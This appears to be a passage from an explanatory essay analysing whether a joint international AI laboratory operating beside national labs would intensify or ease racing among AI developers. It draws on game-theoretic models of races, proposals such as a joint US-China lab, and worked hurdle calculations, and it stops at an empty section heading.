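# Would a joint international AI laboratory alongside national labs slow or speed the race?

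## What a joint AI laboratory is, and what counts as racing

A joint international AI laboratory is a research organisation that several states found, fund and oversee together. Researchers, think tanks and governments have proposed many over the past decade, usually under the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals differ most on what should happen to the member states' existing AI developers.

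Suppose two rival states each have one leading AI developer, and each fears that the other's will get ahead. They sign a treaty to create a joint laboratory, pay half each, send researchers to it and share what it builds. Both also keep their own developers running. The national developers might then slow down, because neither state would need to fear ending up with nothing. They might also carry on as before, alongside a third developer where each side's engineers learn from the other's. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed a joint laboratory for the United States and China, and other plans involve a larger group of states.

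A national lab is any AI developer based in one state and answerable to it, whether the state runs it or shareholders own it. By that definition, the most important national labs at the end of 2026 are private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, singles out as the three most successful, lead frontier development. All three are American companies or belong to one, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international rules would have to cover only five to ten companies if progress keeps depending on ever more computing power. A government that promises to "keep its own lab" while joining a shared one is therefore mostly promising not to interfere with some private companies.

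These companies compete to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. The expensive part is compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a state can see, count and withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A trained model consists of its model weights, a very long list of numbers, so anyone who copies the numbers has the model.

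A joint laboratory can keep a model's weights and let members send queries over a network, or it can give the weights to a licensed body in each member state, which could then adapt the model to its own purposes. Sastry and colleagues regard transferring the weights securely as an extremely hard problem, since each recipient would need very strong protection against theft.

The arrangement between A and B is a coexistence design, in which national labs go on developing frontier models while the joint laboratory works. In a monopoly design, members stop frontier development everywhere outside the joint laboratory. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a plan for a monopoly design. An international agency would monitor compute, only states that made verifiable commitments to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of it, and one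 shared facility would host the frontier training runs. If a ban on outside development held, no national frontier labs would be left to race. A coexistence design leaves them all in place, so it can affect their pace only by changing their incentives.

### Racing, speed and rivalry

Economists who study patents call it a technological race when firms compete to develop something and the first to finish gets the largest reward. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies the idea to AI companies. Speed is worth more to a company with rivals, so it will probably spend less on safety. In the extreme case, companies keep cutting safety until even the winner gains almost nothing, despite the advantages of being first.

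A developer races when it develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would choose if no rival could get ahead of it. It races because it expects to gain from finishing before its rivals, and this expected gain is called race pressure. If first place is worth 100 to a developer and second place 40, the race pressure on it is 60.

Racing is different from speed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose A's developer has 100 units of compute. If no rival could overtake it, it would use 50 for capability research, 20 for safety and 30 for serving customers. With B's developer close behind, it uses 70, 5 and 25. The racing consists of the 20 units added to capability research and the 15 taken from safety. Suppose chips then become cheaper, and the developer has 200 units, which it splits 140, 10 and 50. Its next model arrives sooner, but it is racing no harder because the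 shares are the same.

B's developer will probably have made the same cuts. If so, neither has gained on the other, and both do less safety work than they would like. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which one company cuts its testing, the others match it, and their relative positions hardly change. A company that restored its testing alone would risk falling behind.

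The number of developers does not measure racing either, because a field can have several developers and no racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, a gap Gan calls the hazard externality. In this model, more labs make each lab race harder, provided that the number of labs does not change the danger from the whole industry at a given research share. But Gan also considers an ideal case of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead in that case, each lab bears all the hazard its research adds, and the labs slow to the pace they would have agreed on together.

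Military rivalry is distinct from a race to develop AI, though it often feeds one. Two companies in one city can race for customers, and two hostile states can build up weapons for decades without either hurrying its AI research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines racing broadly enough to cover both companies and states, as developers or "state-like actors" rushing out AI systems for strategic or economic advantage and so making unsafe releases more likely. Sastry and colleagues note that scholars have long debated whether "arms race" is the right term for any of this. A joint laboratory might ease the race between developers in A and B while leaving their armies as suspicious as before, or it might improve diplomatic relations without changing the developers' training schedules.

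Race pressure also depends on where a developer thinks it stands. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of anonymous participants played rival companies. In each round, they chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most development steps at the end achieved "technological supremacy". Games lasted at least five rounds and ten on average. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. We can infer little from this about how large the effect would be in the industry, because the game was short, both players' information was on the screen, and real companies have to consider regulators, customers and employees. The result is still relevant to the hope that a joint laboratory would make states worry less about being second by guaranteeing them a share in good models.

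### How to measure a joint laboratory's effect

Because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals, a test of a joint laboratory has to compare the same developers before and after the laboratory is founded, or its members with similar developers outside it. Such a test could compare at least four things.

The most direct measure of racing is the share of compute that each national lab puts into capability research. If that share fell after the joint lab was founded, while total compute held steady, it would suggest weaker race pressure. However, companies keep these figures private, and there is no sharp line between capability research and ordinary product work.

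The other half of the definition is the share that goes to safety, and its current level is uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the AI industry invests only about 2% in safety research, compared with 50 to 90% of research budgets in other industries. The think tank gave those numbers while arguing for a new European research body, and the comparison depends heavily on what each industry counts as safety. A change in one company's share, counted the same way each year, would be better evidence than a comparison between industries.

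Time to a given capability is easier to see from outside. In Gan's model, which uses this measure, three racing labs get through the takeoff, the period when AI capability climbs steeply, in 18 months, while a common rule on research shares would extend it to 69. The calibration is illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts. The 51-month difference comes partly from the wish to be first and partly from the hazard that each lab shifts onto others, and Gan finds that neither alone explains racing that fast. Outside a model, the measure is harder to interpret because cheaper chips or a better algorithm would also bring the date forward.

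The last thing to watch is whether a developer will delay a release when its tests raise doubts and a rival is close. This comes nearest to what people fear about racing, since a developer has the most to lose from a delay when someone else may get there first. But it can mislead, because a company could hold back a product for six months while training its successor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes in its model a lag between what firms have achieved internally and what they deploy, because the two differ in practice.

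These measures can conflict. Suppose A and B's joint laboratory adds a lot of new research, and both home developers respond by spending more on safety. Racing has eased, but powerful models may arrive earlier than they would have without the laboratory. That would be a success for someone who fears rushed work, but not for someone who wants more years to prepare.

### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

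According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly introduced the phrase at a United Nations AI summit in Geneva in 2017. It now covers projects with little in common. Sastry and colleagues distinguish four kinds by what the institution would do. It could provide computing resources for any large AI research project; train frontier models itself, aiming to do so safely and for broad benefit; build applications for public purposes such as clean energy and medical research; or study how to understand and control the behaviour of AI systems. Only training frontier models would make the joint laboratory compete directly with national labs, although shared compute and safety findings can also help a national lab build stronger models.

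*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly distinguishes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would spread access to advanced AI, from an AI Safety Project, which would gather leading experts and give them large amounts of compute. The Safety Project would get its models through agreements with the leading developers, so it would depend on those developers continuing to build models.

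RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five organisational concepts and proposes comparing their value using Porter's five forces. This business strategy tool examines rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of buyers. RAND recommends it because there is no agreement on the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI, and a common test can help show which concept might deliver the most. For a joint laboratory, the suppliers would include chip makers and the existing firms would include the national labs. But the tool was made to judge how well an organisation can compete in an industry, and a laboratory that scores well might for that reason be a formidable new competitor. Its value to members therefore needs to be assessed separately from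 its effect on the race.

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. They include a public counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project that builds frontier models.

Some of what already exists under the name is not a laboratory. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network that Switzerland launched, as a decentralised network whose partners pool compute, data and talent. The European Commission has compared its "gigafactories" to CERN, and Swissinfo describes them as huge data centres meant to boost Europe's technology infrastructure. An article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, objects that nothing in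 the Commission's initiatives resembles CERN, which rests on a treaty, takes only public money and is independent of direct control by industry or any single nation. A data centre can be useful without these features, but two rivals who mean to share control of a laboratory would need some version of the treaty and the independence.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set out one of the fullest plans for a joint laboratory in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024). He proposes that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries pool their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The partners would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then advance safety research and agree on a plan for going well beyond human-level intelligence, carry out that plan, and finally distribute versions of the resulting systems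 around the world. Security comes first because he thinks that if the partners pooled capability research before it was ready, thieves, some of them reckless, would probably steal the research. He also suggests that the project might have to compartmentalise some algorithmic findings so that one leaker or defector could not take everything to a rival project.

Brundage gives two practical reasons for the merger. Today, each of the best security and safety engineers helps only one project, which may not be the one with the most advanced models. And a project far ahead of all others could take its time when safety required it, without a small rival catching up by cutting every corner. The first reason applies at least partly to A and B, since some of their engineers would work together. The second requires a large lead, which three developers at about the same level would not have, whoever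 owns them. Brundage explicitly leaves open how far his project would consolidate AI development and how far it would complement the development that continues alongside it.

Several other plans are for a bloc laboratory, which has allies as members and excludes at least one main rival. The research group Forethought has sketched a US-led partnership of allies, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers". *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues for a European laboratory. The same think tank, under its earlier name ICFG, would also let like-minded countries outside the EU join. A bloc laboratory with less money or experience than the leading companies may become a catch-up laboratory, one that builds models behind the frontier.

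| Proposal | Members | Purpose | Do national labs continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged frontier project (Brundage) | A growing coalition of companies and countries | Secure, safe and widely shared advanced AI | Undecided; the project would become the leader over time |
| Single training facility (Future of Life Institute) | International, under a monitoring agency | Centralise frontier training | Not at the frontier |
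| Frontier AI Collaborative (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*) | International | Spread access to advanced AI | Yes |
| AI Safety Project (*International Institutions for Advanced AI*) | Leading experts; need not be intergovernmental | Safety research | Yes, and they supply models |
| Bridge-power partnership (*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*) | States that the blueprint calls bridge powers | Sovereignty and more weight in AI governance | Yes, at least outside the partnership |
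| European laboratory (Centre for Future Generations) | EU states, open to like-minded partners | Trustworthy AI and European technology | Yes |
| ICAIN (ITU) | Partners from around the world | Pool compute, data and talent | Yes |

### The claims on each side

Supporters of a joint laboratory beside national labs make these claims:

- A state with a guaranteed share in the laboratory's models has less to lose from coming second, so its own lab has less reason to hurry.
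- Talent and money that now serve competing projects would achieve more on safety together.
- Rivals could build trust by raising their contributions step by step, and the more each put in, the less likely it would be that one was hiding a project of similar size.
- Safety practices worked out in common would spread to the national labs through shared staff and standards.
- A publicly funded laboratory would have different incentives from a company's, and could push private developers to compete on more than speed.

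Critics answer with claims of their own:

- The laboratory would be one more competitor, and the national labs would speed up to stay ahead of it.
- Leakage, the passing of capability to members' national programmes or to outsiders beyond what was agreed, would strengthen the very labs that race.
- Leading companies would do less safety research of their own once a public body did it for them, a risk that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) raises even for a laboratory devoted to safety.
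- Membership would give governments cover, making a national programme look restrained, legitimate or civilian while it went on as before.
- A bloc laboratory would alarm the rival it left out, which would then race harder.
- A catch-up laboratory would absorb money and political attention without changing what the leading developers do.

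## The joint laboratory as one more competitor

The critics' simplest claim is that founding a joint laboratory alongside national labs would make every developer race harder, however good the founders' intentions. This assumes that developers race harder when more of them are after the same prize, and that the joint laboratory would be one more competitor. But an extra competitor might not change the others' incentives, and the new laboratory might replace existing ones, trail too far behind to matter, or pursue a different goal.

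### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) was the first formal statement of the claim about extra developers. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

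A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. EA Forum's *AI race* points out that the model fits any technology, not just AI, where the first team to develop it gets most of the benefit and teams can speed up by dropping precautions.

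The model is easiest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so it gains esx/μ. But its AI is also more dangerous if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it loses x/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

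With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams take every precaution when there are two of them, choose a safety level of two-thirds when there are three, and choose one-half when there are four. The probability of disaster rises from zero to 33% and then to 50%. A team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins, and with more teams it wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful.

The formula depends on enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product, en. Adding a third team to a race between two therefore makes it more dangerous unless enmity falls by at least a third. If working together lowered e from 0.5 to 0.33, three teams would be about as careful as two were before. Critics assume that founding the laboratory would leave enmity unchanged, but many supporters want it because they expect it to reduce enmity.

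Armstrong and colleagues say only that extra teams "can" increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other, which counts against a laboratory where A's and B's engineers could see the other side's progress.

### Gan's hurdle

In that model each team makes a single choice. Gan spreads the race over the whole takeoff period and calculates the strength of each lab's incentive to hurry. Each lab decides what share of its compute goes to capability research, while 5% goes to safety and the rest serves customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, but with less safety knowledge to prevent a catastrophe, a risk all the labs share.

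Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the takeoff period and calls the total the cumulative hazard. Delaying by a month usually lowers this total, and Gan calls the reduction the value of a month, V. If V is 1%, another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. In the main calibration, V is higher when labs are moving faster, so a fast-moving lab has much to gain by slowing down. It slows until V falls to a certain level, the hurdle, and then refuses any further delay.

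The hurdle depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of labs, all equally advanced.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of being paid a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- Π is the commercial prize for the lab that ends up leading.
- B is what a lab's business is worth whether or not it wins the prize.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against it by 2.5.

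A lab that finishes a month sooner saves r and is more likely to win. Each of N equal labs has a 1/N chance of the prize, and a month's head start adds κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) to that chance. Multiplying that increase by Π gives its value. Dividing this value by the total the lab expects to receive, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB).

Against these gains the lab sets the extra hazard. Gan assumes that each lab's work carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so finishing a month sooner adds only V/N. The lab is indifferent when V/N equals the two gains together. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

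V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Adding another lab raises both terms. Each lab accounts for a smaller part of the hazard and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's total value, but Gan proves that this never outweighs the other effects. If a single rule gave every lab the same research share, the hurdle would be just r, because one of them would get the prize whatever their common speed.

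With a prize three times the value of a lab's ordinary business (Π = 3B), the numbers are as follows.

| Number of labs | Nr | Contest for the prize | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

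If a joint laboratory entered as a full competitor beside two national labs, each lab would devote half its compute to capability research instead of a ninth. The takeoff would end almost ten months sooner, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by 22 percentage points. Adding a fourth lab has a smaller effect because capability research then reaches its limit of 95% of each lab's compute, with the other 5% going to safety.

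These are scenario values, and the row for three labs is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would put exactly half their compute into capability research. The model predicts only how the results change when a lab joins or leaves. It assumes that the labs are commercial, in one country and equally advanced, and that each keeps the same research share throughout. It also assumes that a new lab has as much compute as each of the others and takes none of theirs.

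### When each lab brings its own danger

The table favours the critics by assuming that each lab's work carries 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs. Under this assumption, opening a third lab makes research at the other two less dangerous, and they speed up partly for that reason. In reality, opening a new lab does not make training runs at other labs safer.

Gan therefore also considers a version where each lab's hazard stays at a third of the original total, however many labs there are. The hurdle is then 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB). With the same prize, this gives 7.50% for two labs, 8.25% for three, 7.98% for four and 7.50% for five. A third lab still makes the other two race harder, though by much less than in the table. A fourth makes every lab race slightly less hard, because a month's head start adds less to a lab's chance of winning when it has more rivals.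 The number of labs at which the hurdle peaks depends on the prize, and would be four if the prize were worth eight times a lab's ordinary business.

Four labs that each carry a fixed hazard are more dangerous together than three, even if each goes a little slower. Gan finds that the overall probability of catastrophe rises with each added lab, from one to five. A joint laboratory that entered a field of three could therefore reduce racing and still make a catastrophe more likely.

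*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives. The fixed pool fits a joint laboratory that buys chips its members' companies would otherwise have bought, while Gan's assumption fits one that brings new chips. In both cases, a third competitor makes the others hurry.

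Their model also has a critical number of firms. A firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI when there are fewer firms than this, but when there are more, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer, but they make it safer only when the number of firms is below the same critical number. A joint laboratory that took the field past that number could therefore make helpful subsidies for national labs harmful.

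More competitors can also make a developer wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI and finds that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments. If a joint laboratory tried risky things in public, the national labs might let it go first. But in the same model, firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are alike, and a laboratory that taught A's and B's engineers the same methods would make their technologies more alike.

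### Added, merged or far behind

Whether a joint laboratory adds a competitor depends on what happens to the existing labs. Most coexistence designs keep them all open. If there are two equal national labs, an equal joint lab makes three, and the hurdle in the fixed-hazard version of Gan's formula rises from 7.50% to 8.25%. Based on interpolation between the research shares that Gan reports, each national lab would increase the share of compute it devotes to research from about 35% to 50%. That is a large increase, though less than half the size of the jump from 11%.

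Merging two rivals into a joint laboratory has the opposite effect, provided that the old labs close, leaving two labs instead of three. In the main version of Gan's model, the merger lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 5.0% and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. If each lab's hazard is fixed, the hurdle falls only to 7.50%, but there is also one fewer source of danger. The merger helps under either assumption, so the critics' argument does not apply to it.

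However, the formula applies to equal labs, and the merged laboratory would own twice as much compute as its remaining rival. In Gan's model, doubling the compute used for research makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. Whether a bigger, faster leader is desirable depends on how many rivals remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources make AGI safer when there are few competitors, and Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The closures also have to last, because if both parent companies kept a team in reserve and later reopened their labs, there would be four labs instead of the original three.

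A joint laboratory could make national labs hurry even if it is behind them. Gan does not report this case, but the same payoffs cover it. Suppose two equal national labs expect the joint laboratory to finish a year after them. Their hurdle then rises to 8.05%, and this rise is nearly three-quarters of what an equal competitor would cause. If they expect it to finish three years after them, the hurdle rises to only 7.63%, about a sixth of the increase from an equal competitor. The laboratory that is one year behind has this much effect because Gan assumes that finishing first helps a lab but doesn't guarantee it the lead, since customers can switch to a later model. If the first lab to finish were almost certain to take everything, a laboratory a year behind would hardly matter.

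How long a laboratory stays behind depends largely on its chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. In the calibration, the follower is six months behind and 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, the same follower would need only 4.4 months. A well-funded joint laboratory could therefore be clearly behind today and still leave the leader little time to slow down.

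*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a more hopeful account of a follower's effect. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and the danger begins when the leader's capability exceeds what safety research can handle. In the cautious equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader advances to a point it chooses and then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. So a catch-up laboratory need not stop the leader from pausing, and it shortens the pause only if it catches up before safety research does. But this equilibrium exists only when the danger is high enough, and when the danger is low, both firms race.

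Of these models, the one in Gan's companion paper is closest to the rivalry between A and B, because its players are governments competing for strategic control. In its example, each government values a pause by both at 2.5 and a race between them at 1.0. If only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 3.2. Each prefers a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Real governments may not rank the outcomes this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

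The companion paper always has two players, so it can't be used to predict how a third developer would affect the race, but it does suggest that one could undermine a pause. With the example's monitoring costs, a pause holds only if a government has at least 6.89 months to respond to a rival that secretly resumes work. A follower six months behind the leader, with the same compute, would leave the government 4.4 months, which is too short for the pause to hold. If A and B ever wanted to pause their national labs, they would probably have to pause a well-equipped joint laboratory too.

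### A laboratory that does not want the prize

Supporters can object that all these newcomers are ordinary competitors, whereas a public laboratory has no shareholders to enrich. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. This may be because, in the model, rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly. A public laboratory's charter could serve as that kind of commitment, but it would have to be convincing, and some of the several governments paying for the laboratory will want results quickly.

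In Gan's payoffs, a laboratory's motives matter less than what the others would lose if it succeeded. With two national labs whose hazards are fixed, the hurdle is 7.50%. It stays there if the joint laboratory studies frontier models but can never take the prize from anyone. The national labs then race exactly as hard as before, and the only change is any danger from the joint laboratory's own research. If the joint laboratory would instead give its model away after finishing first, there would be no prize left to win. When it is as advanced as the national labs, they face a hurdle of 8.25%, the same as with a third company, because they lose the prize whichever one beats them.

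Giving models away could also slow the race if the joint laboratory trailed the leader. Suppose it regularly released a comparable model a few months after the leader did, so that winning was worth as much as a lab's ordinary business instead of three times as much. The hurdle for the two national labs would drop from 7.50% to 4.50%. This works only if the free models reduce the value of winning and leave the ordinary business intact. If they reduced both in the same proportion, the hurdle would not change.

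Ownership may matter even more. The formula counts a rival's victory as a loss, but A and B would each own half of the joint laboratory. Suppose half the ownership brings half the prize, and all three labs are equally advanced. If A's national lab gains a month, its chance of winning rises by 2κ/9. Half of that gain comes from B's lab and half from the joint laboratory, which A already half owns. A's expected share of the prize therefore rises by only κ/6, compared with κ/4 without the joint laboratory. In the fixed-hazard version, the hurdle for A's government falls from 7.50% to 5.25%.

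Unlike A's government, the shareholders of A's leading company own no part of the joint laboratory, so for them it is a third competitor and the hurdle is 8.25%. Founding the laboratory would therefore give companies more reason to race, even though it would give the two governments less. Since the leading national labs are private companies, the critics' argument is strongest where governments let them set the pace of development. A government that controls the pace has less reason to hurry, but only if it trusts that owning half of the laboratory will bring it half of the prize.

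## Shared access as insurance against falling behind

A government may rush its national lab because it wants to win or because it fears the consequences of losing. A joint laboratory could reduce that fear by giving all its members the same model at the same time. Goldstein and Salib propose a laboratory for this purpose in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025).

Some argue that coming second in an AI race could be fatal. If one state gained a military advantage that nobody could overcome, its rival might not survive a war. A state that saw itself falling behind would therefore have a reason to attack before the leader gained that advantage.

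Goldstein and Salib think arms control, the obvious alternative, suits AI badly. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but a state that gives up frontier AI also loses the cures, inventions and wealth that the same models could bring. They therefore want both states to get the technology at the same time.

A trained model can be copied, so the United States could give one to China and still have its own. If the leading state always handed over its latest model, the other would catch up at once, and being ahead would bring no military advantage. But neither state could trust the other's promise to do this, because a state could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one.

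Goldstein and Salib's solution is for the two governments to jointly run the best laboratory in the world. As long as it stayed the best, each government would know it had access to the frontier.

The laboratory would start as a merger of leading American and Chinese labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it so that it could offer the highest pay and acquire the most compute in the world. It would train one base model and tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would also split inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) roughly equally, because a state with the best model but only a ten-thousandth of its rival's compute could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

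Goldstein and Salib write of the laboratory's "global competitors" and do not ask any other lab to close, so under their proposal it would operate alongside other labs. They do not explain how the two governments would persuade the owners of OpenAI and DeepSeek to merge.

Suppose again that winning is worth 100 and losing 40, so the race pressure is the difference, 60. If the joint laboratory guarantees the loser a model almost as good as the winner's, losing might be worth 90, and the pressure falls to 10. But if the government sees only an even chance of getting that model, losing is worth 65 on average and the pressure is 35, more than half of the original.

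### Gan's result on published findings

Similar reasoning explains why competing companies slow down in Gan's ideal case of open source. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, a lab that puts more compute into research helps its rivals finish sooner too, so it is no more likely to win the prize.

Publication also makes each lab take the full danger into account. With three labs, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as it would move a private one. The lab's benefit from finishing sooner and the extra hazard are therefore both a third as large, and the two reductions cancel out. The hurdle drops from 8.3% to the discount rate, 0.25%, as it would under a common rule.

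In Gan's main calibration, publishing everything at once would reduce the share of compute spent on capability research from 50% to 0.06%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If the only change were that speed stopped affecting who won the prize, the probability would be 12%, because each lab would still ignore two-thirds of the hazard it created. The benefit is smaller when the race is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, coordination lowers it to 3.8%.

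Gan names three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late has a head start for as long as it waits. If it keeps some research private, it again has its own reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

A joint laboratory would share its findings, but the national labs alongside it would be allowed to keep theirs private, so Gan's result doesn't fully apply to this design. A US-China laboratory would deal better with foreign rivals, since each country's most important rival would be a member. Other countries could still benefit if the laboratory's findings leaked.

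### How much sharing would cancel out an extra competitor

Sharing could be useful even if it were far from complete. In Gan's formula for the hurdle, it would mainly affect κ, the contest's sensitivity to a head start. Gan does not calculate the effect of a joint laboratory that both competes and shares, but the formula can be used to do so.

If a joint laboratory enters a race between three equal national labs as a fourth equal competitor, sharing must cut κ by about a quarter to keep the hurdle from rising. Without that cut, the hurdle rises from 8.25% to 10.64%. With four labs, discounting and the hazard externality contribute 1 percentage point of the hurdle, and the contest for the prize contributes κ × 9/7. To bring the hurdle back to 8.25%, the contest part must fall to 7.25 points, which requires κ to fall from 0.075 to 0.056.

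At this lower κ, finishing a year early multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2 instead of 2.5. Sharing would have this effect if it passed on a quarter of every head start, so that whenever one lab gained a month, the others gained about a week.

This assumes that the four labs are equally advanced, that the prize is worth three times a lab's ordinary business, and that each lab carries a quarter of the industry's hazard. It also assumes that sharing benefits all the labs equally and changes nothing except κ. In practice, labs that could use each other's ideas would probably make faster progress, so powerful models might arrive earlier even if no lab raced harder.

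The required cut is different if the joint laboratory operates alongside two national labs, or if each new lab adds danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total.

| National labs before the joint laboratory | Hazard | Hurdle before | Hurdle after, without sharing | κ that restores the old hurdle | Cut in κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fixed total, divided equally | 8.25% | 10.64% | 0.0564 | 25% |
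| 2 | Fixed total, divided equally | 5.00% | 8.25% | 0.0425 | 43% |
| 3 | Fixed for each lab | 8.25% | 7.98% | 0.075 or less | None needed |
| 2 | Fixed for each lab | 7.50% | 8.25% | 0.0675 | 10% |

For A and B, with one national lab each, sharing would have to lower κ by between 10% and 43%. In the third row, κ does not have to fall because the fourth lab lowers the hurdle by itself.

Even a large enough cut would only undo the joint laboratory's own effect on racing. With three national labs and a fixed total hazard, each lab would still spend half its compute on capability research. If sharing halved κ, the hurdle for the four labs would fall to 5.8%. Interpolating between Gan's results suggests that each lab would then spend about 16% of its compute on capability research.

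### Whether the joint laboratory could stay the best

Goldstein and Salib's insurance works only while the joint laboratory is ahead of every other lab, including its members' own. That depends partly on how much the members contribute. Suppose its two members each have 100 units of compute. If each contributes 30, the joint laboratory has 60 and each national lab keeps 70, so the joint laboratory will probably fall behind. If they contribute equally, it has the most compute only when each contributes more than a third of its total.

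This is harder when members have unequal amounts of compute. If A has 160 units and B has 40, equal contributions can never give the joint laboratory the most compute. Even if B gave all it had and A matched it, the joint laboratory would have 80 units and A's national lab would have 120. A would have to contribute more than 60 units, which is more than 1.5 times B's contribution, and then share the results equally.

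The laboratory also needs a comfortable lead to be careful. Suppose it starts from the same point as its nearest rival but has twice as much research compute. On Gan's growth curve, it would complete the takeoff in 14.4 months if its rival took 18, so it could spend 3.6 months on additional safety work before it lost first place.

Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to develop dangerous systems more responsibly than two racing states would. But the laboratory insures its members against falling behind only if it stays the best, so it must speed up whenever a competitor gets close. A private company in either country, or in a third one, could therefore force it to race.

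The governments could prevent this by steering chips to the joint laboratory and away from everyone else. Goldstein and Salib expect it to have "regulatory support" in acquiring compute. But the less compute the national labs have, the closer the plan comes to a monopoly design. Shared access is therefore most reliable when the national labs are weakest, and a government that keeps a strong lab of its own makes shared access less reliable as insurance for everyone, including itself.

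### Whether members would hold back their best ideas

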